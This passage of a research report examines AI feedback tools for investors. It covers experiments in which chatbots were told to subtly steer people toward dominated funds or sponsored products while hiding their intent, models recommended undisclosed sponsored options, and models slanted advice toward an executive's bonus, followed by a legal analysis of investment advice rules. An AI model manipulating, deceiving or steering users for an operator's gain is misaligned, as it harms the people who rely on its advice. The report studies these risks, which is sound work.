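Powdthavee also put 1,201 people in the adviser's role. They endorsed 13% to 14% of the frauds before any pushback, while the models endorsed none. The participants were not professional advisers, so this doesn't show that AI spots fraud better than professionals do. The models also endorsed fewer of the sound, low-risk investments, 44% compared with 78% for the participants.

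Fraud is probably the easiest case, because a promise of 40% a year with no volatility is a well-known warning sign and developers train models to avoid helping with serious harm. Most bad rationales contain a smaller mistake in an otherwise legitimate plan, and a model that passes a fraud test may still fail to flag it. Gemini 2.5 Flash warned strongly about the clearest frauds, but its warnings averaged only 1.93 for medium-risk investments, such as a property fund that borrowed to invest, compared with 3.60 for Claude.

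### Who decides what counts as an error

The AI in these experiments corrects errors by persuading people, and its prompt does not limit it to false beliefs. An operator could replace the misconception with any other statement, supply arguments against it and leave the other instructions unchanged. Ross and colleagues did not test whether the method could talk people out of a true belief, but nothing in their results suggests it would fail.

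Supporters of correction argue that financial misconceptions come from faulty reasoning, which experts can identify, and not from a person's values or identity. These misconceptions can also be expensive. Someone who thinks property is always safe may put all their savings into one building. On this view, a tool that detects the error but stays neutral is withholding help.

The main objection is that the people who accept corrections most readily may also be the least able to check them. In the experiment with neutral statements, participants with less financial knowledge changed their beliefs more and found the chatbot more credible. Perceived credibility accounted for about a third of the link between knowledge and belief change. A persuasive model could therefore mislead the people it is supposed to help, particularly if the operator has something to sell.

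The model is not a reliable judge either. GPT-4o judged the misconceptions inconsistently, and a model's judgment may also depend on whom it works for. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), So and Imas had eight models advise a fictional company on whether to fund projects such as research. They instructed every model to be objective. Cutting this spending could raise profits enough to earn the chief executive a bonus.

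When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting a further 8.1% of the budget on average, compared with a further 4.3% for models that reported to an outside auditor. That difference was not quite significant at the usual level, but a follow-up gave a clearer result. Models reporting to the chief executive increased their cuts by 12.2% of the budget when the bonus was the chief executive's own, and by 4.2% when it belonged to another manager. Three of the eight models in the main test showed no significant effect. The experiment did not test feedback to private investors, but it is a reason not to let a broker's model choose on its own which of the customers' beliefs need correcting.

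A better arrangement is a short public list of errors, each with a source or calculation that the investor can check. Specialists without a stake in the products should write it. The model would only check whether a sentence in the rationale matches an entry and, if it does, show the investor the correction and the evidence. Errors not on the list would go uncorrected, but this is worth accepting because a wrong "correction" may persuade the investor to give up a sound belief.

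### Separating errors from forecasts and preferences

A statement belongs on the list if a document, a calculation or a large body of research can settle now whether it is true. Forecasts don't belong because nobody yet knows the answer, and preferences don't because they are not claims about the world.

| What the investor writes | Type of statement | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| "All S&P 500 funds are interchangeable." | Fact that documents can settle | Say that it is wrong and show the difference in fees |
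| "Actively managed funds tend to earn higher returns." | General claim that research can test | Say what research finds on average, and that one fund may differ |
| "AI companies will beat the market." | Forecast | Ask what prices already reflect, and show the loss if the forecast is wrong |
| "I don't want to own tobacco companies." | Preference | Accept it, and mention any extra cost |
| "I can't afford a big loss, so I chose one technology fund." | Conflict between goal and plan | Point out the conflict and ask which should change |

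Even the S&P 500 example needs care. Funds that follow the index hold almost the same companies, so an investor who means only that is nearly right. The mistake is to conclude that it doesn't matter which one to buy. With illustrative fees, the feedback might read:

> You write that all S&P 500 funds are interchangeable, but they aren't. They hold almost the same companies but charge different fees. The fund you chose charges 0.50% a year, and some others charge 0.05%. If $10,000 earned 6% a year before fees, you would have about $2,600 less after 20 years in the more expensive fund. Do you have another reason for choosing it?

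This corrects the error in the second sentence and then gives the investor a way to check. It does not praise the reasoning first, unlike ExtendAI, which called a fund "a great choice" before listing concerns. Nobody has tested whether a single written correction like this works as well as the conversations in the experiments.

One sentence can also mix an error with a preference. An investor who favours shares that pay dividends may like receiving regular payments, or may mistakenly think of dividends as free extra money. A share's price tends to fall by about the amount of the dividend when the company pays it. Wanting an ethical fund is a preference, expecting it to earn more is a forecast, and believing that it holds no oil companies is a claim that anyone can check against its list of holdings. If the rationale doesn't make clear which of these the investor means, the model should ask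 before correcting anything.

After correction, people in the experiments ended up near the middle of the scale, which is disappointing for a false statement about fees but close to the right result for a forecast. Feedback on an "AI boom" should leave the investor less certain, without arguing that the boom will end.

Investors may reject an accurate correction. The model should then keep the fact in its reply and not soften it, as GPT-4o mini did with its fraud warnings. But the model doesn't need to keep arguing. An investor who has seen that an equivalent fund costs less may still buy the expensive one.

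## How feedback can steer investors toward particular products

A tool can correct every false statement in an investor's rationale and still favour certain funds. An operator or the model can bias which funds the tool criticizes and which alternatives it mentions, without adding anything untrue.

Steering is hard to detect with real products, because the suggested fund may suit the investor better. Greubel and colleagues avoided the problem by asking people to choose between two index funds, one of which was certain to leave them with less money.

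### How one index fund can dominate another

Suppose funds A and B follow the same index. Fund A takes 1 out of every purchase and 10% of the final value, while fund B takes 2 and 5%. If the index doesn't move, an investor who puts in 10 gets back

A: (10 − 1) × 0.90 = 8.1

B: (10 − 2) × 0.95 = 7.6

For an investor who puts in 30, the order reverses:

A: (30 − 1) × 0.90 = 26.1

B: (30 − 2) × 0.95 = 26.6

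A rise or fall in the index multiplies both results by the same number, so it cannot change which is larger. If the index doubles, the investor who puts in 10 has 16.2 from A and 15.2 from B. That investor should choose A whatever they expect from the market and however much risk they accept, so B is the dominated fund for them, while A is the dominated fund for the investor who puts in 30.

Someone who puts x into a fund with a purchase fee β and a final fee α keeps (x − β)(1 − α) times the growth of the index. The two funds in this example give the same result when x is 20. Each fund has one lower fee, so the choice looks like a matter of taste, and people can easily miss that one fund dominates the other.

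### The chatbot that promoted one of two funds

In the experiment, fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, and fund B charged 6 units and 3%. In each of six periods, participants received 100 units and decided how much to invest. Fund A was better for investments of up to 66 units, and fund B for larger ones. The researchers revealed the exact fees only after participants had fixed the amount, so advice could affect only the choice of fund.

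Some participants then chose without advice, and others first consulted a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. The chatbot knew the fees and the amount the person was investing. When the researchers separately asked it which fund was better, it answered correctly 99% of the time. For the experiment, they randomly picked a fund for it to promote. They instructed it to "subtly steer" undecided investors toward that fund and never to mention its commitment to the fund, but gave it no arguments to use.

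Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised that share by 23.6 percentage points, and one that promoted the dominated fund lowered it by 29.3 points. The table also covers a chatbot presented as the bank's own and two kinds of human adviser.

| Source of the advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the dominated one | Gap, in points |
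|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral presentation | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Human, no professional background required | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Human who reported working as a financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

The gap measures pass-through, the share of a difference between two pieces of advice that appears in people's final choices. When two chatbots disagreed completely, the choices of the two groups of investors they advised differed by just over half as much as the advice did.

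Steering investors took very little conversation. Most sent a single message, and the prompt limited each chatbot reply to three short sentences, about the length of one comment from a feedback tool. Investors' satisfaction would also have been a poor warning sign. On a five-point scale, they rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

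Greubel and colleagues doubt that financial literacy alone protects people. Participants who invested at least 67 units tended to know more about finance, and 87.7% of them chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the dominated fund. The high score without advice may not reflect much understanding, though. Among people who invested less, for whom A was better, only 28.1% chose correctly. Most people in both groups therefore picked B, the fund with the lower percentage fee, and many probably followed a rule of thumb that happened to suit those who invested more. The chatbot clearly talked people out of a correct choice, but some of them may have had no firm reason for making that choice.

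The mistakes also cost participants little. Someone who invested all 100 units each period lost about 2% of the fund's value by choosing the dominated fund, or roughly 6 pence at the experiment's average returns, so participants had little reason to check the arithmetic. Investors might take more care with their savings, though real differences in fees also look small when people buy.

### How human advisers compared

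The human advisers were other participants, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they had to promote. They swayed investors toward whichever fund they promoted, but less than the chatbots did. Investors chose correctly 9.9 points less often with a human adviser than with the bank's chatbot when the better fund was promoted, and 13.6 points more often when the dominated fund was promoted.

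The comparison with professionals is less clear, partly because only 200 investors received their advice. When professionals promoted the better fund, their clients chose it 6.4 percentage points less often than people who used either chatbot, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level. When professionals promoted the dominated fund, the difference was 3.6 points and not significant. The experiment gives good evidence that a chatbot can steer investors more effectively than an untrained person, but weak evidence that it can do so more effectively than a professional.

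Part of the chatbots' advantage may come from better arguments. They mentioned fees in 91% of conversations, compared with 81% for the human advisers. Greubel and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each adviser's messages were on a scale from 1 to 9. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7, and adjusting for these ratings reduced the difference in success from 12.2 points to 2.2. The chatbots also ran on GPT-5 mini, so the ratings may be biased toward that model's style, although Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar ratings. Human advisers could also give up the commission and recommend the better fund, whereas the prompt required the chatbot to keep promoting its assigned fund.

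### Pushing investors toward more or less risk

In most investment choices, no option is worse for every investor, and the better fund depends on how much risk suits the person. Google DeepMind tested this kind of choice in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a larger project that covered public policy, finance and health. In the finance part, the researchers asked about 3,300 people in Britain, the United States and India to divide an imaginary sum between a steady fund of large companies and a risky fund of newer ones. Participants answered once, learned more about the funds and then answered again.

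Two of the three groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to argue for one of the funds. For one group, the instructions also called for manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. For the other, they prohibited deceiving people or inventing information. The control group read six cards instead of talking to a chatbot.

The control group also saw one-sided material. Three of its cards praised one fund and three criticized the other. These are the results, calculated from the published counts:

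| Result in the finance task | Chatbot told to manipulate | Chatbot told only to promote | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved most of the money to the promoted fund, after first preferring the other | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Moved much further toward the promoted fund, after first preferring it or splitting evenly | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Staked bonus money on their own final strategy | 62% | 60% | 52% |

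The experiment compared the chatbot with cards, so it does not show how many people would have switched without any persuasion. If fewer than 35% would have, the chatbot's full influence was larger than the differences in the table. Some of its advantage over the cards may come from the time and attention participants gave it, since they had to exchange at least five messages with it.

The chatbot that used manipulative tactics made people significantly more likely to strengthen an existing preference than the other chatbot did, but the difference in how many switched funds was not significant. An operator who bans deception in the system prompt would therefore not prevent steering, because ordinary arguments for one side produce most of the effect.

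Participants did not seem to mind the slant. Those whose chatbot was told only to promote a fund rated it, on average, 3.6 out of 5 for being balanced and objective and 3.8 for treating the best decision for them as its main priority.

The main task used imaginary money, and either fund could be a sensible choice, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. But the order of events was closer to feedback than in the experiment with two index funds, because people committed to an allocation before the model argued with it. Most of those who had preferred the fund the model didn't favor still switched to the one it did.

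### Arguments fitted to the investor

A feedback tool also receives the investor's reasons for choosing a plan. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 Americans who had invested in shares ranked three real but anonymous drug companies as long-term investments and wrote down their reasons. GPT-5.4 read each participant's ranking and reasons, acknowledged them, and then argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance. Participants then ranked the companies again.

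The researchers independently varied two kinds of personalization. For half the participants, the model matched its writing style to their personality, for instance by using exclamation marks for extraverts. For half the participants, chosen independently of the first group, it fitted its arguments to their circumstances and values, and every reply had to connect a point about a company to a fact about the person's life, such as their job, age, income or household. The evidence about the companies stayed the same.

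Fitted arguments had a clear effect. Of the people who received them, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others. They also closed more of the initial distance between their ranking and the model's, on average 56% against 37% for the others. Matching the style had a smaller effect on how many people changed their ranking (53% against 41%), and this effect was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

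The researchers rotated the model's ranking through all six possible orders, so although the model influenced people to move toward its ranking, there was no reason to expect this to improve their choices. People who received fitted arguments reported feeling more influenced, but they did not rate the model as more correct, trustworthy or intelligent. An operator who looked only at users' ratings of the model would have missed the effect.

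This is limited evidence about real trades because nobody invested money, and fitted arguments did not produce larger changes in how likely people said they were to invest in each company. The experiment also had no group without AI, so some of the 35% might have changed their minds anyway after a second look at the data. Writing down reasons first did not stop some people from changing their minds, but without a group that skipped the writing, we can't tell whether it gave some protection.

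The finding is a problem for feedback because the investor profile is what makes comments useful. "You need this money in ten years" is a good reason to question a narrow technology fund. But the same words can introduce an argument for an expensive fund from the operator's own range, and the investor will probably find both arguments more relevant than a general remark.

### Sponsored products in chatbots

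*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines how models promote one product over another when people shop. In the experiment, 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

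On the search page, which listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one. A chatbot that also put them first but described every book neutrally raised the share only to 26.8%. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, the share rose to 61.2%, with no significant differences among the five models. Only 22% of the people in that group reported noticing any bias. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intention, the share fell to 41%, and even fewer people noticed bias.

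The transcripts suggest that disparaging ordinary books mattered more than praising sponsored ones. The persuading chatbots attached caveats and warnings to ordinary books much more often than to sponsored ones, a difference of 55 percentage points, and often described ordinary books in a few flat words. They rarely made up claims. Caveats about ordinary books were the strongest predictor that someone would choose a sponsored one, followed by flat descriptions. These are correlations, since each model chose its tactics in response to the conversation. Nearly every sponsored book received glowing praise, so there was too little variation to measure the effect of praise.

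An e-book costs a few dollars and readers have no objective standard for the best one, so they may be easier to sway about e-books than about their savings. But the tactic would be easy to adapt to a tool designed to point out weaknesses in a plan.

Models also promote products when the instruction is mild. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The prompt encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but left the decision to them. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as an otherwise similar one, but 18 of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of tests and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

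When a customer had already chosen an unsponsored flight, much as an investor seeking feedback may have already planned a trade, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88% of tests. The researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times in these replies, but on average the models did not mention that the flight was sponsored 65% of the time. The models also recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. An investor's written reasons often contain similar clues about wealth.

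Telling models to put the customer first reduced sponsored recommendations from many of them, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini made such recommendations more often, frequently in over 90% of tests. In a separate test with a sponsored lender whose loans were likely to harm the borrower, GPT-5.1 recommended the lender 71% of the time. Wu and colleagues examined only what the models wrote, with no real customers, and newer models may behave differently. Results varied widely among the 23 models, which is a reason to test the particular model a platform uses.

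### Why disclosure may not be enough

Telling investors about the conflict of interest did not measurably weaken the chatbot's influence in the fund experiment. In the version with the bank's chatbot, another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors knew that this bonus depended on their choice, which Greubel and colleagues expected to make them more sceptical. When the chatbot promoted the dominated fund, 35.2% of investors chose correctly, compared with 34.4% without the disclosure.

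However, the notice omitted the most useful fact, which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so a suspicious investor had to guess whether the chatbot was recommending that fund or the better one. The estimated effect of the disclosure is also imprecise. Its standard error is 4 points, so the disclosure could have raised correct choices by almost 9 points or lowered them by 7.

In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues gave one group a more specific warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and labeled each of those products "Sponsored". The share who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the true effect could range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so the label may have helped somewhat but fell far short of solving the problem. Salvi and colleagues suspect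 that people noticed the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments.

A blunter notice may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compares an unlabelled chatbot with one that has a standard "AI-generated" notice and one that has a warning about its purpose. The warning states that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion" and describes the facts, evidence and expert opinions it will use. A banner repeats the statement about changing opinions throughout the chat. The researchers report that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion.

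That experiment followed the procedures of an earlier study on political persuasion, so the difference in subject could explain the better result. The wording could also explain it. Readers can apply a warning about the chatbot's purpose to everything it writes, while a product label applies only to the sponsored product. If a feedback tool promotes fund A by criticizing fund B, a label on A gives the investor no reason to doubt the criticism. If the tool favours A by accident, its operator may not know there is anything to disclose.

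### How feedback can steer without an instruction to promote

In all of these experiments, the researchers told the models which product or position to favour. Nobody appears to have measured how far ordinary feedback, without such an instruction, moves investors toward particular funds. The effect is probably smaller than in the experiments, but it could arise in several ways.

The model may criticize some funds more than others. Suppose an investor plans to buy three themed funds that each hold about 40 companies, and the model warns about concentration in only one. The warning is correct, but the investor may drop that fund and keep the other two, which have the same problem. Checking the comment for factual errors would not reveal the bias. Small differences in praise, such as ExtendAI's "great choice" for one fund and "solid choice" for another, could have a similar effect.

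Feedback can steer investors more directly by naming an alternative, as ExtendAI occasionally did. An investor who reads about a fund's faults and then sees one replacement named has an easy fix and may not look for a third option. The choice of replacement could depend on which fund appears first in the model's input data or which name appeared most often in its training text.

A short product menu can turn general advice into a recommendation for a specific product. Most categories on ExtendAI's platform held only one fund, so suggesting a region could amount to naming a product. Whoever selects the menu therefore decides which product benefits, even if the model has no information about who owns it. For example, a platform's only bond fund might be its own and charge 0.6% a year, when similar funds elsewhere charge 0.1%. Advice to hold more bonds would then steer cautious customers to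 the expensive fund, where they would pay about $100 a year more on a $20,000 investment.

The order of a list of products probably matters less than which products are on it. In the e-book experiment, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot listed sponsored books first without promoting them, which is about 7 points above chance.

The topics in the prompt can favour trading as well as particular products. ExtendAI's prompt concentrated on diversification, and a model with that instruction will often suggest adding something rather than keeping the current holdings as they are. A broker that earns a fee on each trade would profit from the extra trades even if the suggestions were spread evenly over all its funds.

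Finally, a model's default level of risk can steer investors. Suppose a customer plans to hold 50% shares and 50% bonds. One model might generate a warning that so many bonds will limit growth, and another a warning that so many shares could bring large losses. Both warnings are reasonable, but they push the customer toward different products. In the DeepMind experiment, most people who heard a case for the fund they had not preferred moved most of their money into it, which suggests that arguments about risk can be effective.

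Even a weak tendency adds up when one model comments on every customer's plan. If 100,000 customers each invest $5,000 and the feedback moves 2% of the total toward one fund, that fund receives an extra $10 million. A bank's human advisers are biased too, but not all in the same way, so some of their errors cancel out.

### Audits of models without sponsors

Some evidence suggests that models favour certain investments even when nobody has paid for promotion, though it comes from tests of recommendations rather than feedback. For example, Winder and colleagues found a tilt toward American companies and actively managed funds.

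Greubel and colleagues summarize two other studies. Fieberg and colleagues found that models adapt portfolios to the investor but keep some familiar investment biases. Baeckström and Matkovskyy found that recommendations vary with the model and the wording of the prompt, and differ systematically from those of professional advisers. If feedback also varies with the model, an operator could change which funds its customers buy just by switching models.

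Models also differ in their default attitudes to risk. The models in Powdthavee's study were more cautious than people about sound investments, while the small model that replied to posts on r/wallstreetbets was more optimistic than human commenters. An operator cannot assume that a model is neutral about risk, or predict the direction of its bias from another model's results.

None of this work shows whether a model's feedback is harsher on one company's fund than on an equivalent fund from another. The experiment with two index funds could not have detected such a bias, because the researchers invented the fund companies' names and assigned them to the funds at random. That design was right for isolating the effect of the promotion, but real companies such as BlackRock and Vanguard appear in many articles and forum posts of the kind that models learn from. A model might associate one company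 with low fees and mention fees only in feedback on the other's funds, even when both charge the same. Submitting the same rationale twice, with only the company's name changed, would show whether the feedback differs in this way.

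## When feedback counts as regulated investment advice

A comment from a feedback tool can legally count as investment advice even if the provider calls it something else. The provider then usually needs a licence and has to check that the advice suits the customer. If the comment is only information, a European broker can often carry out an order for an ordinary ETF without checking whether the fund suits the customer.

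Whether feedback counts as regulated investment advice depends mostly on whether it points to a specific product, whether it draws on the person's circumstances, and who provides the tool. The table shows how these tests apply to three comments on a planned purchase, assuming that a broker's own tool generated the comments from the customer's profile and reasons.

| Comment | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
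| "This fund is concentrated in a few companies" | Information | Information | Usually information |
| "Consider adding international healthcare funds" | Not advice, unless it leads to one particular fund | Not advice, unless it leads to one particular fund | Probably a recommendation |
| "Hold less of this fund" | Advice if the customer owns the fund, and probably if they only plan to buy it | Advice if the customer owns the fund, and probably if they only plan to buy it | Recommendation |

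These are the most likely readings of the law, but no regulator or court appears to have ruled on how it applies to a language model's comments on an investor's written reasons.

### Personal recommendations in the EU

The EU's main law on investment services is the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, known as MiFID II. It defines investment advice as a personal recommendation to a client about one or more transactions in financial instruments, whether or not the client asked for it.

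Article 9 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) defines a personal recommendation as one made to someone as an investor or potential investor. It must be presented as suitable for that person or take their circumstances into account, and it must recommend a step, such as buying, selling or holding, that involves a particular financial instrument. The definition excludes recommendations made exclusively to the public, but that exclusion doesn't cover a comment on one investor's rationale.

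A tool like ExtendAI almost always takes the person's circumstances into account, because the model receives an investor profile along with the investor's reasons. A disclaimer is unlikely to change this, since European supervisors watch for firms that add disclaimers, or ignore what they know about a client, to avoid the definition of investment advice. Whether the tool's feedback counts as advice therefore depends on whether it recommends a step involving a particular product.

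The comment "This fund is concentrated in a few companies" identifies a product but is not a recommendation. It could become one in context, for instance if the tool displayed it in red beside a button marked "reduce this purchase".

The comment "Consider adding international healthcare funds" recommends a type of fund but no particular fund. Under Recital 17 of the same regulation, a general recommendation about a type of instrument is an "ancillary service". An investment firm that makes such a recommendation must still communicate fairly and clearly, but it doesn't have to assess suitability. But if the platform sells only one such fund, the customer can follow the comment there only by buying that fund, so a supervisor could reasonably treat the comment as a personal recommendation.

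"Hold less of this fund" is advice to sell if the customer already owns the fund, and advice to buy a smaller amount if the customer has only planned the purchase. Article 9 has no separate entry for not buying something, so an operator might argue that a warning against a purchase falls outside the definition, but it would be risky to design a product around that argument.

ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, published a briefing on the definition of investment advice that gives national supervisors some help with borderline cases (ESMA, 2023). It takes newer business models and technology into account. The briefing includes a decision tree and practical cases, according to the Dutch regulator's notice, *ESMA updates briefing on definition of investment advice* (AFM, 2023).

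Once a comment counts as advice, the firm must ask about the client's knowledge and experience, finances, ability to bear losses, goals and tolerance for risk, and may not recommend anything without this information. The firm must also give the client a written statement of how the advice fits their needs, normally before the trade. ExtendAI's profile of a cautious 40-year-old with a stable job would not be enough, because it included no details of savings, debts or knowledge of investing.

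The firm must also consider whether an equivalent product could meet the client's needs, taking cost and complexity into account, which should expose many dominated products. If it advises switching investments, it must be able to show that the benefits outweigh the costs. Automating the advice does not reduce the firm's responsibility for these duties.

### The UK boundary and its newer forms of help

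British law kept the EU definition of a personal recommendation after Brexit, in the UK version of *Article 9 of the Commission Regulation* (2021). Most authorised firms give regulated investment advice only when they make a personal recommendation.

Unauthorised providers face a wider test, under which they generally need authorisation if they advise people on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, even if they don't consider anyone's circumstances. In 1998, an English court found that Market Wizard Systems, a company selling a program that generated buy and sell signals for options, was giving investment advice without authorisation. Generic comments about a sector, such as healthcare, and plain facts about a fund fall outside both tests.

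Since 6 April 2026, firms with the FCA's permission can also offer targeted support. Under the FCA's *PS25/22* (2025), a firm designs suggestions for groups of customers who share characteristics. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA Near-Final Rules On New Targeted Support For Pensions* explains that the firm can direct these customers to products without assessing whether the products suit each person. It must still follow the rules on product design and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

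Targeted support is poorly suited to comments that a model writes about one person's rationale, but a broker could use it for part of a feedback tool. The broker could define a group of customers who hold more than half their money in a single industry, prepare one suggestion for the group, and use ordinary code to identify its members. The model could then explain that suggestion but would not be allowed to make a different one.

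Limited scope advice will probably suit feedback better. The FCA set out the final rules in *PS26/27* (2026) on 2 December 2026. From 2 June 2027, firms can make recommendations on a specific need without assessing a client's entire finances, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA launches limited scope advice framework* (2026). The advice must still be suitable and in the customer's interests, so a firm commenting on one purchase could not ignore a large debt it knew about.

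### Advisers and brokers in the United States

Under the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser is someone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about securities or regularly issues analyses or reports on them. Advisers generally have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state, and they owe their clients a fiduciary duty to put the clients' interests first.

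This definition is wider than the European one because the advice need not concern a particular fund. In a 1987 release on who counts as an adviser, the SEC said that specific advice includes recommendations and analyses of specific categories of securities, such as medical technology stocks. International healthcare funds are a very similar category. A subscription app that commented on customers' plans would therefore probably be an adviser if it regularly made the second or third comment, and even the first could count as analysis of a security.

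Brokers are exempt from the Act if their advice is solely incidental to their brokerage business and they receive no special compensation for it. A broker that charged a separate fee for its feedback tool could lose that exemption.

Brokers must instead follow Regulation Best Interest, which has applied since 2020. When a broker recommends a securities transaction or an investment strategy to a retail customer, it must act in the customer's best interest and not put its own interest first. It must understand the product's risks and costs, have a reasonable basis for believing the recommendation suits the customer, and disclose important facts about the relationship.

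The regulation doesn't define "recommendation". The SEC and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, look at whether a communication could reasonably be seen as a call to action, or would influence someone to trade a security or group of securities. The more a broker tailors the communication to the customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. "Hold less of this fund" clearly meets that test. "Consider adding international healthcare funds" probably does too, because it concerns a group of securities and responds to one person's plan. General education about diversification doesn't meet the test, and a bare fact about concentration is usually closer to education than to a call to action.

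Neither regulator has written a separate set of conduct rules for generative AI. FINRA holds that its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) explains that FINRA's 2026 oversight report has a section on generative AI, and that FINRA expects brokers to adapt their written supervisory procedures to the technology where necessary. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) advises brokers to describe their AI tools accurately, without overstating what they do.

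In February 2026, Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, asked the industry how securities law should deal with AI. *SEC Official Floats Using AI In Adviser-Retail Investor Chats* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that Daly said funds and advisers could one day use AI agents to talk to private investors about fund documents. Charltons Quantum reports that he also asked whether such systems would require registration as an adviser, so he presumably considers that question unsettled.

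### A broker's tool and a general chatbot

The same model can be inside or outside regulation depending on how someone deploys it. In its March 2026 report on the limits of its remit, the FCA wrote that people who use general-purpose models such as ChatGPT or Claude for financial decisions are not receiving regulated advice. A model deployed specifically to provide financial advice "likely falls within the perimeter", the FCA's term for what it regulates. ExtendAI ran on GPT-4o but had instructions to act as a "critical financial advisor". On a real platform, it would look much more like a model deployed to provide financial advice.

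A broker cannot pass responsibility to the company that built the model. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA says firms remain responsible for AI services supplied by third parties.

Someone who acts on a general chatbot's comment has much less protection. Slaughter and May's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026) reports that "advice" from AI platforms is outside the remit of Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. The national compensation scheme does not cover it either.

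The lawyer Gareth Fatchett asked several widely available models for specific financial advice, and argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026) that the FCA's conclusion about general chatbots "deserves serious scrutiny". The wording of the law partly supports him. If a customer pastes a plan into a chatbot and it replies "hold less of this fund", the reply concerns the merits of a particular investment and responds to the customer's circumstances. In the FCA's favour, the developer did not set up the chatbot as an investment service, and it answers questions on every subject.

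In the United States, the question is whether a chatbot company is in the business of giving advice about securities. Publishers of general financial newspapers are exempt from the Advisers Act, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court extended the exemption to newsletters whose advice was impersonal. A comment on one person's reasons is hard to describe as impersonal, but a company that sells a general assistant may still argue that it isn't in the business of investment advice.

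Britain may change the regulatory boundary. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, published on 6 July 2026, recommended first that the boundary be secured and adapted. The review gave the FCA three to six months, until early January 2027 at the latest, to consider extending it to general-purpose models, according to Scottish Financial News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*.

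An extension of the regulatory boundary looks unlikely soon. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said in October that the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI. Parliament and the government set the boundary, so they could still extend it without the FCA's encouragement.

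### Conflicts of interest

All three legal systems restrict how brokers use feedback to sell their own products, but they rely on disclosure to different degrees. EU firms must take steps to prevent or manage conflicts of interest and may use disclosure only as a last resort. Those that describe their advice as independent cannot keep commissions from fund companies. The UK has banned such commissions on most retail investment advice since 2013. Neither ban stops a firm from earning fees on funds it runs itself.

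US advisers must eliminate conflicts or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Brokers must at least disclose conflicts connected with their recommendations, and must mitigate incentives that could lead an employee to put the firm's interest ahead of the customer's. Because the mitigation duty concerns employees' incentives, it does not fit a system prompt that tells a model to favour the broker's own funds. The broker must still act in the customer's best interest, but only if the model's comment is a recommendation.

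In 2023, the SEC proposed a more direct rule that would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralize certain conflicts of interest in the technology they use to interact with investors. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, as *Investment Adviser Compliance* (2026) notes. This leaves American investors relying heavily on disclosure, which did not measurably weaken steering in the experiment with two index funds.

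Comments that are not advice can still break the law. EU and UK investment firms' communications must be fair, clear and not misleading, and FINRA requires brokers' communications to be fair and balanced. A firm's tool that warned investors about concentration only when they held competitors' funds could breach these rules without recommending anything.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has also banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban covers brokers and general chatbots alike, but it applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

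The European Commission's guidelines count financial loss as harm. Whether that harm is significant depends on factors such as its severity, its duration, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, rather than on a fixed threshold in euros.

Suppose a tool uses false urgency to move a customer's €20,000 into a bond fund that charges 0.6% a year instead of 0.1%. The customer loses about €100 in the first year, which hardly seems significant, but about €3,400 after 20 years if both funds earn 3% a year before fees. A regulator would have a stronger case if the tool had done this to thousands of customers, but nobody can say with confidence where the threshold for significance lies.

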